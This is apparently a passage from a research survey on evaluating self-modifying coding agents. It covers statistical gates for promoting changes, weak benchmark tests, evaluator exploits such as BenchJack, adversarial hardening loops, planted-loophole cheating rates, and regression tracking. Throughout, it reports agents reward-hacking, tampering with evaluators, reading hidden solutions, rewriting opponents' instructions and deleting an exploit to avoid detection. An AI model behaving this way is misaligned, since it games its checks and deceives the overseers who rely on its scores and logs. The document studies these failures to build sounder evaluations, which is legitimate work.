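A less demanding option is to limit the risk for each candidate and ignore the total over the run. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) does this with a betting game. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the tasks where the candidate and the incumbent disagree. It bets half its wealth on the candidate on each one, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the wealth reaches 20, the loop promotes the candidate. Eight wins in a row are enough, as are 11 wins with 2 losses.

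If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is fair at best, and a fair game turns a stake of 1 into 20 at most one time in 20. This limit holds no matter when the gate stops, so the gate can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good raises the error rate.

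ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that improved their own prompts, using only 40 maths problems to judge each change. In one setting, the models answered with some randomness and no real improvement was available. A greedy rule, which accepts any change that raises the score, made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them proved false on separate problems. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run, but so did an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems. These results therefore don't show that the betting game is better than a simpler test.

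In another setting, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. PACE accepted that removal and no other change. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the greedy rule made false promotions but ended with the same accuracy as PACE. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the greedy rule did worse than PACE on average and varied much more between runs.

PACE is poor at detecting modest gains because it bets half its wealth every time. The wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of disagreements. A candidate that disagrees with the incumbent on 20% of tasks and wins 60% of those scores 4 percentage points higher, but PACE would usually reject it even with thousands of tasks. With a smaller bet, PACE would detect such gains, though more slowly.

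The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, as ZayxShawn acknowledges, so false promotions can still accumulate over a long run. The theory doesn't cover reusing the same 40 problems to generate later candidates either.

### One error budget for the whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the risk over the whole run. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's requirement of a proof with a statistical test of whether a change improves a chosen score. One option is to give the k-th test a share of the total risk equal to

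α(k) = α ÷ (k × (k + 1))

The shares add up to at most α, so with α = 5% the chance of any false promotion is at most 5%. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their shares, and restarting the loop doesn't reset the count.

This formula has no term for decision histories, because Wu and colleagues require fresh evidence for every test. The loop has to settle on the candidate before drawing new tasks. They also allow random draws from a fixed pool that the loop has used before, but the guarantee then covers only the score on that pool. For a 500-task benchmark, the test would certify only that the agent improved on those 500 tasks, and the agent could still be severely overfitted to them.

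The clearest experiment on the Statistical Gödel Machine used simulated runs that tuned a numerical integration program over 40 rounds. A rule that accepted any gain on eight paired tasks made at least one false promotion in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used about 8.9 times as many paired evaluations. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% significance level also produced no false promotions, with a slightly higher success rate and fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

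In another set of simulations, the shared budget reduced the proportion of runs with a false promotion from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Almost all the false promotions it prevented were of changes that made no difference. The shared budget also accepted fewer useful changes than the 5% test and ended with lower scores.

The shrinking error budget makes small gains very hard to detect. Wu and colleagues calculate how often their test would detect an improvement when a candidate wins 55% of its paired comparisons and the test can use up to 512 of them. It would do so 28.7% of the time at a 5% error level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level allowed for the tenth test. No test could exceed 14.6% at that level.

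They also prove that if each test can use only a limited amount of evidence, even an endless run will accept only a finite number of changes. A loop with a fixed-size promotion test and a lifetime error budget therefore eventually stops improving, even if better versions exist.

The method has had little testing on real learning systems. In one run, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, accepted a change that gained 11.9 points in the test, then rejected one whose 0.4-point development gain disappeared there. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to show how often it errs. In the paper's current version, they treat their older learning results as exploratory and no longer count them as certified improvements.

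Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds this kind of budget into a larger system for coding agents. Its gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It subtracts a penalty because the edit may change the tasks the agent faces, and accepts the candidate if the result isn't below a small tolerance. Sengupta says nobody has proved the guarantee still holds when the agent generates its own candidates.

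That question can't be answered from Sengupta's experiments. The gate was too slow, so Sengupta left it out of the live runs on 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two strong models solved four or five extra tasks in those runs thanks to other parts of the system, such as writing tests to reproduce each bug.

### Accepting some mistakes

If false promotions usually do little harm, it may make sense to allow a few. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* proposes TRUST, which limits the expected share of bad promotions rather than the chance of making any. Each real promotion then makes more of the error budget available for later ones. A language model reads the history and gives promising candidates a larger share of that budget. This can't invalidate the guarantee because the model allocates the budget before the test.

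TRUST compared well with the other gates over 30 rounds on question-answering and programming tasks, using 200 validation examples. On average, 45.6% of the greedy rule's promotions failed to improve the agent, compared with 2.8% of TRUST's. The final gain, averaged over the six combinations of model and task, was 24.8 points for TRUST, 23.6 for the greedy rule and 22.4 for PACE. One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no changes, and another accepted three across all its runs.

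So false promotions again did little harm on average, but they did real damage on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, where the greedy rule finished 3.7 points behind TRUST with one model and 7.1 points behind with the other. A loop that starts from a weak harness and has many large improvements to find can probably tolerate a loose gate, at least early on. False promotions matter more once real improvements become rare, because they then make up a larger share of the changes the loop accepts.

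The formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured result. With the main experiments' settings, TRUST guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of promotions will make the agent at least 10 points worse. This guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the validation examples, and the researchers don't know how to set that correction from data. When they removed it in one setting, the share of promotions that weren't improvements rose from 10% to 23%.

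### What the guarantees assume

All these gates treat each hidden task as a separate piece of evidence. SWE-bench tasks come from only 12 projects, and many share the same test commands and file layout. Suppose a candidate learns how to run Django's tests properly, and this alone fixes 30 Django tasks without breaking any others. The sign test counts 30 independent wins, enough to pass REUSE at round 20 in the example above, although all 30 have the same cause. A candidate could therefore pass by improving only on Django.

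Dependent outcomes also undermine anytime-valid tests. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which studies how to certify the reliability of deployed agents, gives the extreme case of tasks that all succeed or all fail together. Even if each task has exactly the success rate that the test assumes, the betting argument behind the test no longer holds.

The guarantees also assume that the tasks come from a stable distribution. If a provider updates the model behind an agent, or users start asking for different work, the evidence for earlier promotions is out of date. Wu and colleagues point out that starting a new error budget for each period doesn't solve this. Sengupta's penalty for changes in the tasks partly addresses it, but requires knowing how much an edit can change them.

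Existing systems are most likely to break the third assumption, that nothing else leaks. REUSE requires the hidden tasks to be independent of the starting agent and of all information available to the proposer. This independence fails before the first round if the underlying model's training data included the benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine broke the assumption more directly, because the model that diagnosed its failures was given the private tests.

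A gate that stops early can leak how easily a candidate passed if the proposer can see how long the test took. Researchers also adapt to the test when they look at the hidden results, adjust the prompts and start again, so their earlier runs should count towards the number of rounds.

Even when all three assumptions hold, these gates certify only that the score will rise on similar tasks. Reward hacking usually carries over to hidden tasks, so a candidate like the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 could win nearly every disagreement and pass the strictest sign test.

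## Adversarial testing of the evaluator and the agent

Hiding tasks from the proposer does nothing about mistakes in how the evaluator marks them. Suppose an agent really solves a share p of the tasks, and the evaluator wrongly rejects a share r of its successes and wrongly accepts a share f of its failures. Then

expected score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × f

An incumbent that solves 40% of tasks scores 43% if the evaluator accepts 5% of its failures and rejects no successes. A candidate that also solves 40% scores 52% if the evaluator accepts 20% of its failures. A hidden test that uses the same evaluator shows the same 9-point gain, and a larger hidden test only makes the loop more likely to promote the candidate, so the evaluator needs testing too.

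*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) uses "outcome validity" to mean that a positive result shows the agent succeeded at the task and a negative result shows it didn't. "Task validity" means that succeeding at the task requires the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. An evaluator that accepts a wrong fix violates outcome validity, and a task that the agent can solve by recalling a fix it has already seen violates task validity.

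### Wrong and empty solutions

The easiest check is to run the evaluator on an empty submission, which it should fail. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team requires every evaluator to fail the unfixed code and pass the official fix, and repairs any that don't. This catches an evaluator that passes everything, but not one that passes a nearly correct fix.

Finding that second kind requires deliberately wrong solutions. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered the official fixes for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and ran the altered versions against the benchmark's own tests. Some alterations followed 32 preset rules, such as making a condition always false, and GPT-5-mini wrote ten more for each task. At least one altered fix passed in 385 tasks (77%). Rule-based alterations passed in 50 of these tasks, and GPT-5-mini's passed in 380.

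The 77% probably overstates the share of tasks with weak tests, because an altered fix can be a valid alternative. A stricter count gives 211 tasks, or 42%. For each of these, the researchers obtained a new test that the official fix passes and an altered fix fails, and the test passed their checks for excessive strictness.

The researchers examined 77 of the 385 tasks by hand. In 43 of them, the tests covered too few inputs, and in 13 they checked too little of the result. For example, one Django fix should make a function return page objects, but its test converts each result to a plain list before checking the contents, so a version that returns plain lists also passes.

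### Stronger tests

Li and colleagues then added 1,014 new tests to the benchmark, which lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) also wrote tests for code near each fix that the existing tests never ran. They rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing solutions from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

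An earlier method, *UTBoost* (2025), had found 169 wrong solutions that SWE-bench Verified counted as passes. When Yu and colleagues applied it to their 30 agents, the average score fell by 0.7 points, compared with 14.6 for their own method. The number of weak tests that researchers find depends on how thoroughly they search.

The results also depend on how many of the new tests are unfair. Yu and colleagues checked their tests by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the official fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks instead gives a rejection rate of 15.2% and an average drop of 11.2 points.

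These 53 tasks got through even though the method uses language models to look for over-specific tests and loosen them. Li and colleagues use a more mechanical check. They rewrite the official fix without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops, and discard any test that the rewritten fix fails. But none of their rewrites changes the wording of a message, so a test that requires one exact warning, like the scikit-learn one, would survive this check, and only screening by a language model might catch it.

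When inputs are fixed, a program can also store the answers, as the fake C compiler in the SpecBench experiment did. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends generating fresh secret inputs for every measured run and checking the complete output. To mark answers to new inputs, the evaluator can run the official solution on the same input and compare the outputs, or check a property that every correct answer must have. For a sorting function, the output must be in order and contain exactly the items in the input. Checking only the order would accept an empty list, so the property checks also need testing on wrong solutions.

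### What SWE-bench's users and maintainers did

Tests that reject correct work are also common in SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's February 2026 audit of 138 difficult tasks, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, and 18.8% had tests for behaviour that was not in the task description. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that is not in the description, so most correct solutions fail immediately.

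The research group Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. OpenAI's results imply that at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are flawed, even if every task outside its audit is sound.

OpenAI responded in February by recommending SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, because of a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). These reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the real share could be higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*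 reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The maintainers of SWE-bench have changed less. In November 2026, SWE-bench's home page still listed Verified with 500 tasks and didn't mention either audit. It marks the results that the team ran or checked itself, and in May the team released ProgramBench, a benchmark in which models write whole programs from scratch. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the maintainers fixed many tasks that didn't run reliably, though Epoch still leaves out 16. Anyone who evolves an agent on SWE-bench Verified should add the stronger tests that Yu and colleagues have published.

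### An audit of ten benchmarks

Better tests don't help if the agent can interfere with the program that runs them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that audits benchmarks for this problem. BenchJack uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's code and find where the evaluator relies on something the tested agent controls. The coding agent then builds a submission that aims for the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks.

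BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. A few basic design faults caused most of the damage. In some benchmarks, the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, and in others, the evaluator trusted output that the agent could have altered. One such fault can expose nearly every task, while many other flaws affected only one.

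The audit shows that an attacker who has read these evaluators' code can fool them, but it doesn't show that published scores come from cheating. (The paper also cites OpenAI's February audit as evidence that tests accept wrong solutions, but most of the faults OpenAI found were tests that reject correct ones.) A self-modifying agent falls between an ordinary agent and BenchJack. It may start without the evaluator's code, but it gets many rounds of feedback and keeps whatever works.

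Patching the benchmarks blocked almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, it found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmarks to their original designs, because code patches can't separate an agent and an evaluator that run in the same place.

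### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, start by running the agent and the evaluator in separate sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Only a specified list of output files passes between them. The list has to be short. For one Astropy task, it originally covered the whole project folder, so the agent could replace genuine tests with its own.

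They then run a loop that *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) introduced in June. One agent tries to pass without doing the task, a second repairs the evaluator, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that it is still possible. The cycle repeats until the first agent fails or the budget runs out. Terminal-Bench's official repository has adopted an early version of the loop to find exploits.

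In the newer study, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna ran the loop on Terminal-Bench tasks, and stronger models then attacked 102 of the repaired tasks. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker:

| Evaluator | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks, no help | Successful attacks, given known exploits | Successful attacks, given the evaluator's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
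| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation helped a great deal against attackers who couldn't read the evaluator's code but hardly at all against those who could. A loop that shows private tests to the model diagnosing failures, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did on SWE-bench, is closer to the last column, where 63% of attacks succeeded even after the repairs.

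Repeated repair worked better than a single round. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and repaired the evaluator once, with the same checks on each repair, 83.3% of attacks by an Opus 5 that could read the code still succeeded. Dropping those checks lowered the attack success rate to 72.5%, but it made the evaluator too strict, and the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 83.0%.

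Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem on Kernel-Bench, where they checked repairs only against the official solutions. The repairs blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code that those solutions didn't use. A repaired evaluator therefore needs testing on varied correct solutions as well as wrong ones.

The exact number of hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is uncertain. Zhong and colleagues found that 13 of the 89 tasks were hackable, while Zeng and colleagues found 47. Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks across five benchmarks, so the difference may come from how they counted tasks rather than how strong their attacks were.

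Separating the evaluator from the agent has to protect the evidence as well as the evaluator's code, because the Darwin Gödel Machine fooled a hidden detector by removing the markers the detector relied on. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent calculates every score on held-out data with a standard evaluator, so the score never depends on code that the tested agent wrote.

### Planted loopholes

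Researchers can also test the agent by leaving a loophole open on purpose and recording who uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, published in May, did this with 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. The agent can play normally, but it also has access to a simulated file system containing loopholes of four kinds:

- a hidden file with the solution
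- a bug in the game's code that allows illegal moves or leaks information
- a file containing the opponent's instructions
- a file whose contents go straight into the opponent's instructions

Because the researchers planted the loopholes, a program can detect their use without a judge. Each model played every game five times, in sequences of three rounds with a continuous memory. The table gives the share of sequences in which the model used the loophole at least once:

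| Model | Read the solution | Exploited the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Changed opponent's instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
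| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% | 2.9% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% | 0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% | 2.9% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

Rates differ widely between loopholes, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for the bug and by far the highest for changing the opponent's instructions, so a model's behavior on one planted loophole is a poor guide to its behavior on another. The bug column has only about 25 sequences per model, so most of the differences in it could be chance.

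In further experiments with five of the models, cheating generally became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again in later rounds of the same sequence. If a self-modifying agent records even one successful exploit in its lasting memory, that record could shape everything it does afterward.

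The rates measure how often agents use a loophole, which isn't always cheating. The standard instructions don't forbid opening other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open one out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. But they argue that repetition and the models' written reasoning point to deliberate cheating in many cases.

A self-modification loop could use the same method to compare each candidate with the incumbent. Both run on the same model, so a higher rate would suggest that the edit caused the increase. But because the rates are so low, detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 700 runs of each version.

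### Reviewing accepted changes

A self-modification loop promotes far fewer changes than it tries, so a reviewer has time to read each promoted change closely. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own harness but adopts a change only after such a review. A panel of language models can block any change to the agent's code, and its approval no longer counts if the agent edits the change after the review.

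The same team audited the logs of its benchmark runs. With Claude Opus 5, Ouroboros passed 387 of 445 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The audit found that one pass came from a shortcut, and discounting it lowered the score from 86.97% to 86.74%. On SWE-bench Pro, the audit found that both Ouroboros and the rival agent Codex had accessed official solutions through web searches or the projects' histories. After the researchers removed every task where either agent had done so, Ouroboros solved 58.2% of the remaining 655 and Codex 59.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

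These audits are useful, but the developers were checking their own agent. The runs also used frozen versions of the agent, so they don't show whether reviewing changes to it prevents overfitting.

Models make mistakes when they review tests. The Qwen team built a judge to decide whether a task's tests match its description. Its best version had a precision of 76% against human labels, so about a quarter of its positive verdicts were wrong. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-based review did so in 4.1%. Weak tests are the fault most likely to cause false promotions, because they let wrong solutions pass.

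Reviewers of a self-modifying agent should check how a change affects the evidence as well as the code, because an edit that disables a detector can look like routine cleanup.

### When the findings return to the loop

Once researchers tell the proposer which loophole an agent used, that loophole becomes development data. If the agent then stops using it, the agent may have become more honest or may have found another loophole, and repeating the old test wouldn't distinguish these cases. BenchJack's second round of attacks showed that patching the evaluator has the same drawback.

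The best reply is to hold out attacks the way tasks are held out. Zeng and colleagues tested their repairs with publicly documented exploits that the repair process had not been given, and with stronger models than the one that ran it. A self-modification loop could give the proposer the results for some kinds of loophole and save other kinds for the final report. The rates in Roth and colleagues' games varied greatly between kinds, so the saved loopholes should be of different kinds, not new examples of the same kinds.

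Repairing the evaluator also changes what its score means. The Qwen team argues that no fixed evaluator stays effective as the agent improves, but the statistical gates that decide promotions require the same evaluator for the incumbent and the candidate. One workable compromise is to repair the evaluator at planned intervals and rerun the incumbent on each new version before comparing it with any candidate.

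*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* calls for a new audit whenever the tasks, the evaluator, the scoring rule or the harness that runs the tests changes. A self-modifying agent changes its harness with every promotion, so a full audit each time would take a lot of work. Running the evaluator in a separate sandbox reduces the need for full audits, because an edit can then affect only the files passed to the evaluator.

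### When the agent recognizes the test

A file containing the answer to a word puzzle is a rather obvious trap. An agent that suspects a trap may leave the file alone and then cheat in real work, which would make the measured cheating rate too low. It could also treat the file as part of the game, which would make the rate too high. Roth and colleagues can make the file less suspicious by hiding it deeper, surrounding it with decoys or encrypting it, but this also makes it harder to find.

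Tests that use real flaws are more convincing than tests that use planted ones. Zhong and colleagues have released 323 tasks that frontier models hacked, and researchers could run a self-modifying agent on the unrepaired versions and count how often it exploits their flaws. The count would be less certain than with planted flaws, because a judge has to decide whether each pass was a hack. The tasks are also public, so later models may learn about them in training.

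Models can also show signs of knowing that they are being tested, even without a trap. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, while solving a Django task, wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". Wang, Li and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic documented, in which Claude Mythos Preview deleted its exploit after using it, to avoid detection. Expecting hidden tests is harmless in itself and may only reflect familiarity with SWE-bench, but hiding an exploit is much more worrying because reviewers rely on the logs.

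The harness can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Ouroboros adds a paragraph to each Terminal-Bench task forbidding the agent to look up the benchmark's tests or solutions. This precaution is reasonable, but it reveals that the task comes from a benchmark, so the results are weaker evidence of how the agent behaves without the warning. A self-modifying agent could find such cues in its logs and add code to its harness that behaves differently under test. A reviewer could find that code, but there would be no such trace if the model recognized the cues on its own.

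An agent's awareness of a test matters more or less depending on what the test measures. If the evaluator is sound and the agent cannot tamper with it, that awareness does not change whether a fix is correct, although the agent may be less careful outside the test. A low rate of cheating on planted loopholes is weaker evidence, because an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same result.

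## Following agents over time and into real use

Most results so far come from scoring an agent once, at the end of a run. If its score rises from 40 to 46 tasks out of 100, the agent may have gained 6 tasks and lost none, or gained 16 and lost 10. The final score also can't show whether the gain will last on next month's tasks, or which accepted edits produced it.

### Separating a useful change from another try

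A passing test shows that one piece of code works, but Zhou and colleagues argue that it doesn't show whether the agent kept anything useful from writing that code. Suppose an agent fails a repair task, saves a note about the project's test command and solves the task on its second attempt. The note may have helped, but an agent that saved nothing might have done just as well, because it would also have had a second try and seen the error messages from the first.

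The survey proposes comparing the changed agent with a frozen control, a copy that gets the same tasks, tools, budget and chances to repair its work but doesn't keep the change. Both copies then attempt later tasks that weren't used to produce or select the change. The change counts as an improvement only if the agent that kept it does better on those tasks.

This control can make a gain disappear. In ContinualSkillBench, one of the benchmarks Zhou and colleagues review, agents that built up a skill library over a sequence of tasks sometimes improved no more than agents that adapted only within their context. Task order can also matter, because an agent may learn the wrong lesson from a misleading early task and apply it for the rest of the run. FinEvo-Bench, which covers financial work, therefore pairs evolving agents with frozen ones and shuffles the task order.

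### Scoring every saved version

To see when a gain appeared, researchers can save the agent after every round and have a separate program score all the saved versions on held-out tasks once the run is over. Plotting these scores next to the loop's own shows where the two curves diverge. For the question-answering agent that reused the same 20 questions, they diverged after the first round. Researchers still have to report the last version or one they chose using other tasks, not the version with the highest held-out score.

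Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, used this design in November 2026 to test whether a short statement of values changes what a coding agent builds. The agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, improved a solver (a program that does the task) and wrote tools to help with that work. The harness stayed fixed, so the setup is closer to AlphaEvolve than to the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the same evaluation would work for an agent that rewrites its harness.

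The experiment had six conditions and six tasks, including packing circles into a square, matching product records from different sources and playing the number game 2048. Four conditions used value statements based on a psychological theory of human values, one used a placebo text of similar length, and one told the agent that it had no values. Each condition had ten runs per task, and each run had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, for a total of 360 runs and 5,400 sessions.

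The held-out data stayed outside the agent's workspace. In circle packing, for example, the agent worked on odd numbers of circles from 27 to 99, and the scorer used 38 even numbers. Scripts checked the task files for leaked answers. Before every session, the loop restored the original values and safety rules, so the agent couldn't gradually rewrite them.

The table compares each text with the no-values condition across all six tasks. Each score is the chance that a run with the text beats a run without values, minus the chance that it loses. A score of 0 means no difference, and 1 means the run with the text always wins.

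| Text in the agent's instructions | Final held-out score | Area under the held-out curve |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Placebo | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | −0.20 |

The openness statement told the agent to prefer bold changes to small, safe ones. Its advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance, at least on these six tasks.

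The curves also contain information that the final scores lack. On circle packing, the runs with self-transcendence values finished well ahead of the runs without values (+0.56) but did slightly worse over the whole curve (−0.08), so they must have been behind for much of the run and overtaken the others late. On 2048, the conservation runs did almost as well as the no-values runs over the whole curve (−0.08) but finished clearly behind (−0.46). The researchers might have ranked the conditions differently if they had stopped after five sessions.

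Final scores are noisy even with ten runs. On 2048, the placebo scored significantly worse than no values (−0.50, p = 0.037). The placebo text had nothing to do with the task, so this difference is probably due to chance. There are 30 such comparisons of final scores, and one or two should look significant by chance at the 5% level. Studies of self-modifying agents usually run each method only one to five times, so differences of this size between their methods may also be due to chance.

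### Tasks written after the search

New models usually have more recent training data, so a split by date keeps working only if the benchmark keeps adding tasks, as SWE-rebench does. According to Zhou and colleagues, the SWE-rebench team found signs that contamination inflates some results on SWE-bench Verified.

But a score can also fall because the newer tasks are harder, as they were by design in version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, where Fable 5 lost 50 points. To separate the causes, evaluators have to run the starting agent on the new tasks as well. Here is an invented example:

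| | Old tasks | New tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Evolved agent | 55% | 36% | 19 points |
| Gain from self-modification | 15 points | 6 points | |

The loop didn't select the starting agent for its scores, so that agent's 10-point drop must come from harder tasks, contamination of the old tasks or chance. The evolved agent dropped 9 points more, which is the part of its gain that didn't carry over to the new tasks. Those 9 points may not all be overfitting, because a better harness may matter less on harder tasks. A third set of tasks, old but never used by the loop, would help separate overfitting from the effect of harder tasks.

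The VERSE experiments came close to this design, but most of their newer tasks were in different programming languages from the older ones, so the comparison could not fully separate the effect of a task's age from the effect of its language.

### Abilities lost along the way

A promotion test that looks only at the average will accept a change that fixes 16 tasks and breaks ten. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting two rates for every update:

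- acquisition rate = share of tasks that the agent solves after the update but not before
- regression rate = share of tasks that the agent solved before the update but not after

These rates need a baseline, because agents also gain and lose tasks by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on 20 of 100 tasks and always gets the same result on the rest. If evaluators run the same agent twice, the second run will on average gain five tasks and lose five. An update with a 5% regression rate may therefore have broken nothing. To check, evaluators need to run the old version twice and see whether the update loses more tasks than the repeat run did.

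A growing harness can cause forgetting even when nothing is removed from it. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, September 2026) measured this with 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, one on business workflows and one on a wide range of software. It introduced tools in stages, starting with those that the most tasks need. Each task enters at the first stage that has everything it requires and is run again at every later stage. It did the same with skills, which are written procedures that the agent can look up, and with specialist agents that a lead agent can delegate to. The benchmark has 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialists in 17 sequences.

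In the main test, an agent with no memory of earlier stages used each version of the harness. Performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% as tools accumulated, 13.8% as skills did and 46.4% as specialists did. These are relative changes, so a 46.4% drop would take an agent from 50% to about 27%. The agent still had everything it needed, but it had more to choose from. The drop for specialists is probably so large because the lead agent had no tools of its own, so choosing the wrong specialist made it fail the task or waste a lot of work.

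In a second test, the agents could learn between stages and keep memories, prompts or skills. Agents that learned with the growing harness performed 1.2% to 3.3% worse than agents that learned with only the capabilities each task required. Ke and colleagues also found that the methods that best preserved old abilities were sometimes worse at learning new ones.

These experiments only add capabilities, and they do so from outside the agent. A self-modifying agent writes its own tools and can test each one before keeping it, so it may forget less. But loops that reward new features give little incentive to remove old ones. In 15 of 60 runs of an experiment described by Zhou and colleagues, a proposer added a rule against a failure that had never happened, because harmless input looked like a familiar problem. A loop that could only add rules never removed it.

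People who edit harnesses by hand have the same trouble. Another study in the survey followed 35 consecutive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the model held fixed, and the agent's quality rose and fell with changes to the harness.

### Taking a change back out

Rerunning old tasks shows that something went wrong, but not which edit caused it. The simplest way to find out is to delete one edit from the final agent and retest the agent. This measures what the edit contributes alongside everything the loop has added since.

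Deleting an edit doesn't undo its influence on later edits. Zhou and colleagues cite work on agents that kept every skill they wrote. Their performance improved at first and then declined, and removing the original harmful skills recovered only part of the loss, because later skills had copied the errors. To measure an edit's full effect, researchers have to return to the version before the edit and replay the rest of the run without it, using the same tasks in the same order.

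Replaying the second half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run would cost about $11,000. The proposer's output is random, so it would also suggest different edits the second time, and one replay without the edit can't separate the edit's effect from ordinary variation between runs. Researchers would need several replays with the edit and several without it. Replaying makes sense for one or two changes that seem to matter a lot. For the rest, deleting the edit from the final agent is a reasonable substitute.

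### Would a maintainer merge it?

All these designs still use the benchmark's tests to decide what counts as success. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. The patches came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

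Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The share they would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, according to daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Some rejected patches were badly written, and others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

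Maintainers don't accept every human patch either, so METR used human-written patches as a baseline. If maintainers would merge 70% of human patches, for instance, merging 35% of an agent's patches is half the human rate. The finding that half would be rejected is already adjusted for this baseline.

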